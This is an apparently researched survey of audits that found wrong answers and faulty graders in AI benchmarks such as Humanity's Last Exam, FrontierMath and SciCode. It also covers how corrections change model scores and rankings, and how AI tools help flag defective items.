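A study of physics questions gives a lower figure. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) investigated how well AI models can find mistakes in written reasoning, which required hard questions with reliable answers. The exam has 228 physics questions, counting related fields such as biophysics. The researchers excluded those with images, multiple-choice questions and those that only tested recall, which left 99. They found that the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of these, and reported the errors to the organisers.

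The 16% covers only wrong reference answers. Yeadon and colleagues dropped another 11 questions while labelling solutions to them. Some contradicted themselves or were physically ill-posed, and three described imaginary universes too loosely to determine one answer. Others had several defensible answers. One of these used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles, and the reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard.

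Fourteen of the 16 wrong reference answers belonged to the 79 questions that the researchers kept for the main study. Adding the 11 defective questions they dropped gives at least 25 faulty questions out of 99. The same review therefore yields an error rate of 16% for wrong answers alone and at least 25% when defective questions are included.

These 99 were not a random sample of the exam's physics questions. Recall questions may contain fewer errors because their answers are easier to look up, and questions with images may contain more because a diagram can also be wrong or unclear.

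### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check and repair the whole public set. They judged each question's wording, final answer and written solution separately, because a fault in one doesn't always affect the others. For example, a bad written solution doesn't affect a model's score if the final answer is right.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged whether each of the three parts was valid. Several AI models also attempted each question up to eight times, and another model compared their answers with the reference answer. Zhai and colleagues rechecked questions where the answers disagreed, but did not take agreement as proof that the reference answer was right. Reviewers inside the company made the final decision. They passed a question only if they had positive grounds to think both its wording and its answer were sound, and 668 questions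 passed unchanged.

The second stage dealt with questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science that seemed faulty but repairable. Two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, first to the question, then to the solution and finally to the answer. AI models could suggest further versions. The internal reviewers chose one version or combined several, changing as little as possible and preserving what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained undecided, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

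Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but many of the revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The score results, which cover only text-only questions, can be used to estimate how many questions had their wording or answer changed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.94 percentage points on those questions and 7.78 points across all text-only questions. If the gain came entirely from the changed questions, they must make up 7.78/29.94, or 26%, of the text-only set. The results for four other models also give 26%, and two more give 24% and 29%.

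If the rate is similar for questions with images, about 650 of the 1,143 revisions could have affected a score, and the other 500 or so only corrected an explanation. Some of the 650 were small. In computer science, 95% of the faults in question wording were errors of notation, formatting or terminology. Faults in the answers were more serious. In all five subjects, most of them were incorrect answers, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

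| Audit | Questions | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | Reference answer is incorrect or impossible | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same 99 | As above, or the question is defective | At least 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only, all subjects | Wording or answer needed revision | About 26% |

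The table doesn't show which subjects have the most errors, because each audit defined errors differently. Zhai and colleagues, however, applied the same procedure to all subjects. Among the questions that failed their first stage, they judged 38% of answers wrong in biology and medicine and 37% in mathematics. Biology may therefore be no worse than mathematics, where reviewers can establish that an answer is wrong without searching the literature.

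The two audits that cover physics differed greatly in how often they reached a verdict. Zhai and colleagues could not decide on most of the physics answers that had failed their first stage. Yeadon and colleagues reached a verdict on nearly all of their questions, and in a pilot their annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a model's final answer was correct. The comparison is imperfect because Yeadon and colleagues had chosen questions suited to such judgements. Still, many of the 689 undecided questions may only need more time from the right specialist.

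#### What the repairs changed

Several of the published repairs correct clear mistakes. A chemistry question used wrong molecular masses for a complex of three protein and three lipid molecules, so its equations had no solution. With the right values, the lipid's mass comes out at 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin, a known lipid. A medical question attributed complete paralysis of one of the eye-movement nerves to damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. It should have placed the damage in the midbrain, where that nerve begins. In a mathematics question, the official formula did not match a direct count of the first few cases.

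Another repair is easier to dispute. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a small "draft" model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm's formula. An engineer who measured the rate on a real machine might well get the original answer. The question still has two reasonable readings because it lacks a phrase such as "in theory".

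#### Effect on scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models five times on each text-only question and averaged the results. They report average gains of 7 to 10 points on the whole set and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, HLE-Verified | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
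| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The repair broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. But some gaps shrank. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from five points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking to less than two points behind.

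After the repair, every model scored higher on the changed questions than on the whole set, with a difference of 14 points for Grok 4.1 Fast. This would be expected if many of these questions had entered the exam only because their reference answers were wrong. The models used during selection may already have answered them correctly, in which case the questions would have been filtered out if their reference answers had been right.

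The method of repair could also have raised the scores. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to flag suspicious questions, and their prompts for proposing corrections included earlier model responses. If reviewers adopted a wrong answer on which the models agreed, those models were wrongly credited with a correct answer. Specialists made the final decisions, which should have limited this, but the published scores can't separate these errors from valid corrections. Specialists could test for the errors by solving a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old answer, the new one or any model's response.

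The repair also changed how overconfident the models appear. Each model gives a confidence rating with its answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and the share of answers marked correct. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, because much of its apparent overconfidence had come from errors in the reference answers. Correcting faulty wording raised the models' average confidence by only 2 to 11 points, so low confidence is at best a weak sign that a question is defective.

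Everyone who wrote HLE-Verified works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points and four of the six competing models in the table gained more, so the repair doesn't seem to have favoured it. But Alibaba employees chose the final version of every repaired question. They also judged whether each repair preserved the question's original purpose, and this judgement was not independent of a company that competes on the benchmark.

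### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which has access to part of the benchmark.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in *FrontierMath* for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI also commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this error rate with ImageNet's and said they would expand the reviews and the rewards for reporting errors.

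Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate remained low for more than a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the original estimate as 7%, covering fatal ambiguities and faults in the answers or in the scripts that check them. At the time, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

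Ordinary use revealed a few faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records repairs to two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Staff fixed the grader for one problem and regraded stored responses, which gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. They corrected the wording of the other problem and reran it on every model that had scored above 10%, and two of those models solved it. Epoch AI also corrected a public sample problem after finding that several models had correctly solved the misstated version.

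On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to review them thoroughly before it released new scores. It published the corrected version a month later, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of changes.

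| Part | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of faulty problems, but Epoch AI removed 14% of them, compared with less than 2% in the lower tiers. Research-level problems may be harder to repair, but Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so a few difficult cases make a large difference.

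Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors". The commentary *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by abvx, mentions lost signs, off-by-one counts and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. This second-hand account gives no numbers, but its examples fit Epoch AI's description. Because the grader checks only the final result, one wrong sign in the last line of a long, otherwise sound solution is enough to spoil a problem.

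All models scored higher on version 2, and their rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, so the corrected benchmark was already close to saturation. The stable rankings suggest that the errors had mostly lowered all models' scores, as in HLE-Verified, rather than giving some models an advantage.

#### What the errors did to an earlier forecast

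In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much of the benchmark was beyond the models of the time. It pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The best single run solved only 29% of them, but together the runs solved 165, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that repeating the runs many times would raise the combined share to no more than 70%. Allowing for errors in another 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach.

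Version 2 undermines that conclusion, because 43% of the problems in these tiers had errors. If 70% were solvable and 43% were faulty, the total would exceed 100%, leaving no room for problems that were sound but too hard. Models may have solved some of the faulty problems, since not every error prevents a match with the reference answer, or the 70% estimate may have been too high. Either way, the calculation is now weak evidence that a fifth of the benchmark was beyond the models. Many of the 125 problems that no run had solved may have gone unsolved because of errors rather than difficulty.

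### Why the early estimate was so low

A small sample can't explain the difference between 1 in 20 and 42%. Reviewers have to check at least 20 problems to find an error rate of 1 in 20. If 42% of the problems were faulty, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem among 20 random ones would be about 1 in 3,500. If a third were faulty, as the May review suggested, it would be about 1 in 300. With a larger sample, both chances would be even smaller.

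Problems added to the benchmark later could have been worse than the early ones, but it is hard to believe that they account for almost all of the 128 faulty problems. A version from late November 2024 already had 180 problems. If only 5% of those were faulty and all 180 stayed in the benchmark, almost all of the other 120 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 would have had to be faulty to reach that total.

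Epoch AI may also have applied a stricter standard in 2026 and corrected details that the earlier reviewers would have accepted. This could explain part of the rise from a third of problems flagged in May to 42% changed in June. It can't explain most of the difference from 2024, because Epoch AI called the errors critical, and the flags in May were for fatal errors. Most likely, the second reviewers missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. If the problems were as faulty then as later audits found, these reviewers caught only about one error in eight.

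Time is probably one reason. A reviewer, like any other solver, needs hours or days to solve a FrontierMath problem from scratch, but can read the author's solution and judge whether the method works much more quickly. Expertise in the right branch of mathematics is also scarce. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems for the launch announcement and said that they were not really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

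The benchmark's protection against guessing also made errors harder to see. Its answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, chosen so that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. The answer to the misstated sample problem, for instance, was 281,718,171,540. In an ordinary exam question, a teacher might notice that a negative length or a probability of 3 is impossible, but nobody can tell by looking at a twelve-digit count whether it is off by one.

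Like the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath's reviewers in 2024 had few good model solutions to compare with. The six models that Epoch AI tested at launch each solved less than 2% of the problems, so a failure was almost no evidence that the reference answer was wrong. By 2026 models could solve many of the problems, so a disagreement with the reference answer was stronger evidence of an error in it.

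A wrong official answer can mislead a reviewer who sees it first. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues asked seven AI models to find mistakes in written solutions. For 82 solutions with wrong final answers, the models flagged a mistake 66 percentage points less often when the researchers presented the solution's own answer as correct than when they supplied the true answer. That rate was also 39 points lower than when the models had no reference answer.

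Conversely, when the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with false official answers, the models reported mistakes 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a correct step in the middle of the reasoning. The study did not test human reviewers, who may resist this pressure better than AI models do. But reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam received a reference answer and solution with every question, so they faced the same temptation to accept the reasoning because it led to the expected result.

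## How repair changes scores and rankings

A repair changes a model's score by the share of items repaired multiplied by the change in the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a repair affects 10% of the items. If model A's accuracy on those items rises from 10% to 80%, its score rises by 0.10 × 70, or 7 points. If model B's rises from 10% to 60%, it gains 5 points. The lower-scoring model overtakes the other only if its gain is larger by more than the original gap between them, so A overtakes B if it started less than two points behind.

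The rule also helps check whether a reported gain is plausible. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version of WorkBench, a set of office tasks for AI agents, and 57% on the corrected one. Corrections to wording or reference answers affected 56 tasks, or 8% of the benchmark. They could explain the whole 8-point gain only if GPT-4 had failed all 56 tasks before and passed all of them afterwards. Other fixes changed the grader or the data that agents could read. Including them raises the share of affected tasks to about 14%, so accuracy on those tasks would have to rise by only about 57 points to explain the gain.

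Removing items changes a model's score by the share of items removed times the difference between its accuracy on the remaining items and on the removed ones. Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their AI auditor had flagged in five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the average score rose on all five. The models had therefore done worse, on average, on the flagged tasks than on the rest. This could be because the flagged tasks were faulty or because the auditor tends to flag hard tasks.

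### Ten test sets and the 6% condition

In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller studied ten test sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For each set, they compared the given labels with a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong. They flagged that many items, starting with those where the model gave the strongest support to another class. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a random sample of flagged items was reviewed. They said whether the item matched the given label, the class the model predicted, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers confirmed the given label.

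On average, 51% of the flagged items were errors. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the sketches of QuickDraw.

Workers confirmed 2,916 label errors in ImageNet but agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428. Northcutt and colleagues corrected those 1,428 labels and dropped the other mislabeled images, and the ranking of 34 models stayed essentially the same. On the 1,428 images alone, however, the correction almost reversed the ranking. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

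The originally mislabelled images made up only 2.9% of the corrected test set, too few to affect the overall ranking. To find out what share would change it, Northcutt and colleagues calculated the effect of randomly removing images whose original labels were correct. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 once originally mislabelled images make up about 9% of the test set.

The paper's abstract calls this an increase of "just 6%", meaning a rise of about 6 percentage points, from 2.9% to about 9%. The share of wrong labels therefore has to triple before the two models swap places. By the study's formula, that means removing about 70% of the images whose labels nobody had found to be wrong. The figure doesn't mean that rankings change once 6% of labels are wrong. ImageNet already had about 6% confirmed errors, and its ranking held. The threshold applies to these two models on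 this dataset, and other pairs swap at other points or not at all.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the annotators' habitual mistakes, or that developers chose newer designs because they scored well on the faulty labels. The way the images were selected may also have affected the rankings. A ResNet-50 model flagged them and suggested the replacement labels, which favors models that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 rose to second place on these images.

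### Labels that favour one kind of answer

POPE tests whether vision models report objects that are not in a picture. Its questions, of the form "Is there a … in the image?", cover 500 photographs, and the answers come from the labels of an older collection, MSCOCO. Half the answers are "yes". For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all the images and agree on each label. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

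Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and compared 17 models on both versions. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, although its F1 score rose from 90.1 to 91.3. The larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to second as its score went from 88.7 to 94.1. The smaller model answers "yes" more readily. Judging by their counts, it said "yes" to about 73% of the roughly 350 questions originally labelled "yes" that they corrected or dropped, against 46% for the larger one. Under the old labels, all of those "yes" answers had counted as correct. All 17 models had originally scored within five points of each other, so a modest advantage was enough to change the order.

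Correcting a benchmark's labels can also leave a study's conclusion unchanged. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a method that lets a vision model answer after a single look at an image when the answer seems reliable. Of 234 such answers that counted as wrong under POPE's original labels, 137 are correct under the corrected RePOPE labels and 41 are excluded as ambiguous. The method was more accurate than its main competing method with either set of labels. On the hardest version of POPE, its lead was 1.3 points with the original labels and 1.6 or 1.8 with the corrected ones, depending on the setup.

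In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues studied four datasets in which people had judged whether a text agrees with its source. They took 160 examples from each and had a group of four language models relabel them. Where the group disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

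With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and its rank among nine models rose from third to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth, and its accuracy dropped from 76% to 73%. The models are ranked by how well their probabilities separate consistent texts from inconsistent ones.

These datasets have only two labels, so correcting a label reverses whether each answer to that example counts as right. About 13% of the labels changed, so GPT-4's gain of 10 points implies that it had given the corrected answer on nearly 90% of the examples whose labels changed, while DeBERTa's loss implies about 40%. DeBERTa had trained on uncorrected labels and may have learned the annotators' mistakes.

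The checking method also favours GPT-4, because it was one of the four models whose disagreements decided which labels to recheck. GPT-4o was not one of the four and gained about as much, so this bias probably doesn't explain most of the gain. But models from the same company may make similar mistakes, so GPT-4o may have benefited from the bias too.

### SciCode-Verified

SciCode tests whether models can write programs for research problems in fields such as physics and chemistry. Each problem has several steps, and a model solves it only if every step passes. *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited the 65 test problems and found 263 faults. At least 192 could make the tests reject correct solutions, while eight made the tests too lenient. One test required more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides, and another depended on a particular sequence of random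 numbers.

One expert audited each problem, and a second tried to reproduce every fault and refute every fix. When the second expert could not confirm a fix, the team redid it. A correction to one problem led the team to audit that problem again and redesign the tests for six later steps. The team dropped one problem because it had no unique answer.

Twelve models passed 45% to 60% of the steps before the repair and 84% to 98% after it. They solved 9% to 27% of whole problems before the repair and 69% to 92% after it. Whole-problem scores rose more because a single faulty step can make a whole problem impossible, and 58 of the 64 remaining problems had at least one fault that could reject a correct solution. Seed 2.1 Pro dropped from first to sixth on whole problems, and Kimi K3 from first to tenth on steps. Most scores come from a single run, though, and only one point separates seventh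 place from tenth on steps.

Hu and colleagues also graded the models' old responses with the corrected tests to separate the effect of the tests from that of the instructions.

| Model | Steps passed, original | Old responses, corrected tests | New responses, corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 of 287 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
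| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

The corrected tests alone account for 20% to 35% of the gain. The rest comes from clearer instructions and chance differences between attempts, which the experiment can't separate. Hu and colleagues say they added only details that a well-posed problem needs, but a model told which sign convention to use has one fewer decision to get right, so part of the gain may come from easier problems.

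In five steps, the reference values changed because the same reference program gave different results with newer software. On four of these steps, all four models that Hu and colleagues compared went from fail to pass. They therefore graded every response in both an older and a newer software environment and accepted it if it passed in either. This added seven to nine passed steps per model, mostly in one problem that needed a plotting library missing from the older environment. They graded the original and corrected benchmarks the same way, so this procedure doesn't explain the difference in scores between them.

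### Rescoring the same responses

Rescoring saved responses, when the repair allows it, ensures that changes in scores don't come from chance differences between runs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases, and rescored three models' responses on three of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Repair | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
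|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench SARA, 96 tax questions | Grader reads decimals and accepts a correct zero | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| RuleArena Tax, 300 cases | 27 corrected reference answers | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| ConditionalQA, 285 questions | Missing answers count as zero | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

The SARA grader deleted decimal points before parsing numbers, so it treated \$259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Fixing the grader moved Luna from first to last of the three models, but their scores are within four questions of each other and each model answered each question only once.

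Repairing RuleArena cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 cases to four. Only 27 of the reference answers (9%) changed, but Gemma gained credit on 25 of those cases and Haiku on a net 15. Haiku lost credit for one response that had reached the old, wrong answer by coincidence, through different calculations.

ConditionalQA's grader skipped questions when a model had no recorded answer, for example because the model's output was in an invalid format. Gemma had no recorded answer to 53 questions. Counting these as failures lowered its score by almost 11 points and turned a near tie with Haiku into a clear lead for Haiku.

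*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a larger drop. It replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 agent runs on a clean database and compared the final state with the reference. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction affected the four agents unevenly and changed which of them were in the leading group.

Rescoring can't show the full effect of a fault that also influenced what the models wrote. OpenExempt supplies models with solved intermediate amounts, some of which are too low. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* collected new responses to 69 cases, with added assumptions that gave each case a definite answer. Haiku got 50 right with the original amounts, 68 with recalculated ones and 69 with none. Using the recalculated amounts changed Luna's and Gemma's scores by only one or two cases.

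### When the grader is weak

Correcting a reference answer helps little if the grader still rejects responses that match it. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) repaired a benchmark in which agents load and transform data, and tested the effect of each repair on an agent that had passed 46 of 203 items. Removing unreliable columns from the reference data alone let it pass four more items, and fixing the grading script alone let it pass 15 more. Both repairs together added 20, so at least one item needed both. With both repairs, a second agent rose from 41 to 66, tying with the first.

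Omni-MATH contains 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Its creators trained a language model, Omni-Judge, to decide whether a response matches the reference answer. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) edited 647 problems to restore missing information and remove clutter. They also set aside 247 problems that an exact-answer grader might not mark fairly, such as those that ask for a proof. They then had Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each mark five models' responses to the other 4,181.

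| Model | Marked by Omni-Judge | Marked by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini ranks third when Omni-Judge grades the responses and first when GPT-5 mini does. The two judges' scores for Gemini differ by about 3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest quarter. The study doesn't include scores on the unedited problems, so it measures the effect of changing the judge but not of editing the problems.

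Two judges can give a model similar total scores while disagreeing on many individual responses. GPT-5's scores from Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini are only about one point apart, but the judges disagreed on 338 of its responses. These figures imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 responses that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Two mathematicians checked 100 of the disagreements, excluded those caused by faulty problems or reference answers, and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest. In one case, it did not treat 1/2 + √93/6 and (3 + √93)/6 as equal.

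Replacing the judge isn't enough either, because Ballon and colleagues had not systematically checked the reference answers. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, such as (2, 9). GPT-5 gave the complete solution. GPT-5 mini, the better judge, followed its instructions and marked the solution wrong because it didn't match the reference. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for a mistaken reason.

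### Why some rankings hold

Repairs to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath raised scores but mostly preserved rankings, while corrections to BIRD changed rankings considerably. Almost no model will match a wrong twelve-digit answer in the key, so correcting it helps all models. Faults in POPE's labels and BIRD's queries instead favored models with particular tendencies, such as readily answering "yes" or counting duplicate entries. The share of faulty items can't explain why rankings changed more in BIRD than in FrontierMath, since it was above 40% in both FrontierMath and the corrected sample of BIRD.

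Small repairs usually have little effect on rankings. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) removed between 3% and 7.7% of the questions from three coding benchmarks because their wording or tests were faulty. The correlation between the rankings before and after removal was 0.98 and 0.99 for two of the study's three measures, and 0.88 for the third.

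*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared common-sense benchmarks with revised versions. Most revised versions ranked models much as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, a revision of WinoGrande, but its ranking predicted models' performance on other tasks no better than the original's. Some of the revisions aimed to remove shortcuts rather than wrong answers, so the result is weaker evidence about how ordinary corrections affect rankings.

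### Does a higher score show that a repair is correct?

A wrong repair can raise scores as easily as a correct one. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 items, and reviewers replace the reference answer with the model's own answer on 100 of the items it failed. Its score rises from 80% to 90%. If the model was right on only 40 of those 100 items, and all other items are graded correctly, its true score is 84%. The repair therefore replaced a score that was 4 points too low with one that is 6 points too high.

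A correct repair can also lower scores, as in ConditionalQA, or move them in both directions. Tu and colleagues report that after repairs to ScienceAgentBench, the score of Qwen3-8B without further training rose from 6.5% to 8.2%. The score of a version trained further for such tasks, on a different measure, fell from 43.1% to 41.2%, apparently because the old benchmark had overstated its performance.

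Across four models, Hu and colleagues traced all 164 newly passed steps in SciCode-Verified to recorded corrections. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but the tracing doesn't show that each correction was right or left the problem equally hard.

### Controls

If a repair removes items, some of the change in scores may be due to chance. Removing 50 random items from a 500-item benchmark typically raises or lowers a 70% score by about 0.7 percentage points. Researchers can measure the effect of chance by repeatedly removing the same number of items at random and comparing the resulting rankings with the ranking after the repair. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an audit called BenchMarker, in which removing badly written questions changed rankings more than random removal did.

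The same review points out that this control doesn't prove the writing faults caused the change. Badly written questions may also be harder or come from particular subjects. Matching the random questions to the removed ones in subject and difficulty would help, but the faults themselves make questions look difficult. A better test is to repair the questions instead of removing them, then compare the same models on both versions.

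Reviewers should not see the models' responses or any reference answer. They should receive some unflagged items so that they don't assume every item is faulty. Nahum and colleagues hid the labels from their reviewers but gave them only disputed examples. In SciCode-Verified, the second expert saw the first one's findings, and every reviewer was an author of the paper.

When a repair requires new responses, researchers should run each model several times on both the old and the new version. If a model's score on the old version varies by three points from run to run, a three-point gain on the new version is weak evidence that the repair had any effect. Regrading the old responses with the new grader, as Hu and colleagues did, shows how much of the gain comes from the grading alone.

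## Using AI models to find and repair errors

Expert time is the scarcest resource in an audit, so auditors increasingly have AI models search for errors first and ask people to check what the models flag. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro both worked this way. Such a search wastes reviewers' time if it has low precision (the share of flagged items that are really faulty), and it leaves errors in the benchmark if it has low recall (the share of faulty items that it flags). Precision is easier to measure because reviewers only have to check the flagged items, while to measure recall they need a set of items whose faults they already know.

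### Response statistics

Strong models usually do better than weak ones on a sound question. Suppose 100 models are tested on a science benchmark, and eight of the ten best models fail one question while seven of the ten worst pass it. The reference answer may be wrong, and the weaker models may be making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Exam boards have long used such patterns to find bad questions.

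*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* applies this idea to AI. It draws on the theory of educational testing, including work on scalability coefficients, which measure how consistently test takers who pass a hard question also pass easier ones. The procedure uses the marks that many models have already received to pick out questions with unusual patterns. A language model then reviews each one and explains what might be wrong, and people make the final decision. According to *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 84% of the questions flagged across nine benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. After one benchmark was revised, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

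The statistics take little compute, but they require results from many models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. A sound question can also look unusual if it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't. Some faults leave no unusual pattern. If the reference answer is a long number with one wrong digit, every model fails, as might also happen on a very hard question. The 84% precision doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method misses.

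### Disagreement with the reference answer

Auditors can instead have several models answer each question and flag those where the models disagree with the answer key. This works on a new benchmark, but the result depends on the rule for counting disagreement. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* describes a test on clinical pharmacology questions, where a question was flagged if two models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The published percentages imply that this rule flagged 11 of 87 questions. Six of the 11 had a real problem, but the rule missed 11 other problem questions, so its recall was only 35%.

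A looser rule caught far more on BIRD, the benchmark of database queries. *SALUS* had four models write a query for each task and flagged the task if most of their results differed from the reference result, even if the results also differed from one another. In a random sample of 200 tasks, this majority vote caught 60 of the 68 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 25 others.

Both rules miss a faulty item when the models give the same wrong answer as the answer key. The rules also compare only final answers, so they can't detect a container that lacks the necessary software or a test that accepts incomplete solutions.

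### Auditors that read the whole task

In coding and agent tasks, a fault is often a mismatch between two parts that look fine when reviewed separately. For example, the instructions for one ScienceAgentBench task specify `ecg_1000hz.csv` as the file to analyse, but the reference program reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`.

BenchGuard, a tool by Tu and colleagues, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference program, grading script and environment settings together. The model works out from the instructions what a correct output should look like, then checks the other parts against that. Finally, it merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Ordinary software checks run alongside, and people decide which findings are real. The model can also read recorded attempts by AI agents, if they are available.

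Tu and colleagues tested five models from three companies on 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BixBench benchmark. Experts working independently of BenchGuard had already revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 faults. The best model identified 13 of the 24, and the five models together identified 20. The whole audit cost \$14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

BenchGuard also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates from different models. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to review the ones that didn't match an expert revision. Most of these were warnings about scoring, choices of scientific method or minor wording, but some pointed to possible further inconsistencies in five tasks. In one task, the reference program drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models flagged this, but the expert revision had not. A finding like this lowers BenchGuard's measured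 agreement with the experts even though it may well be right, so Tu and colleagues don't treat that agreement as a measure of precision.

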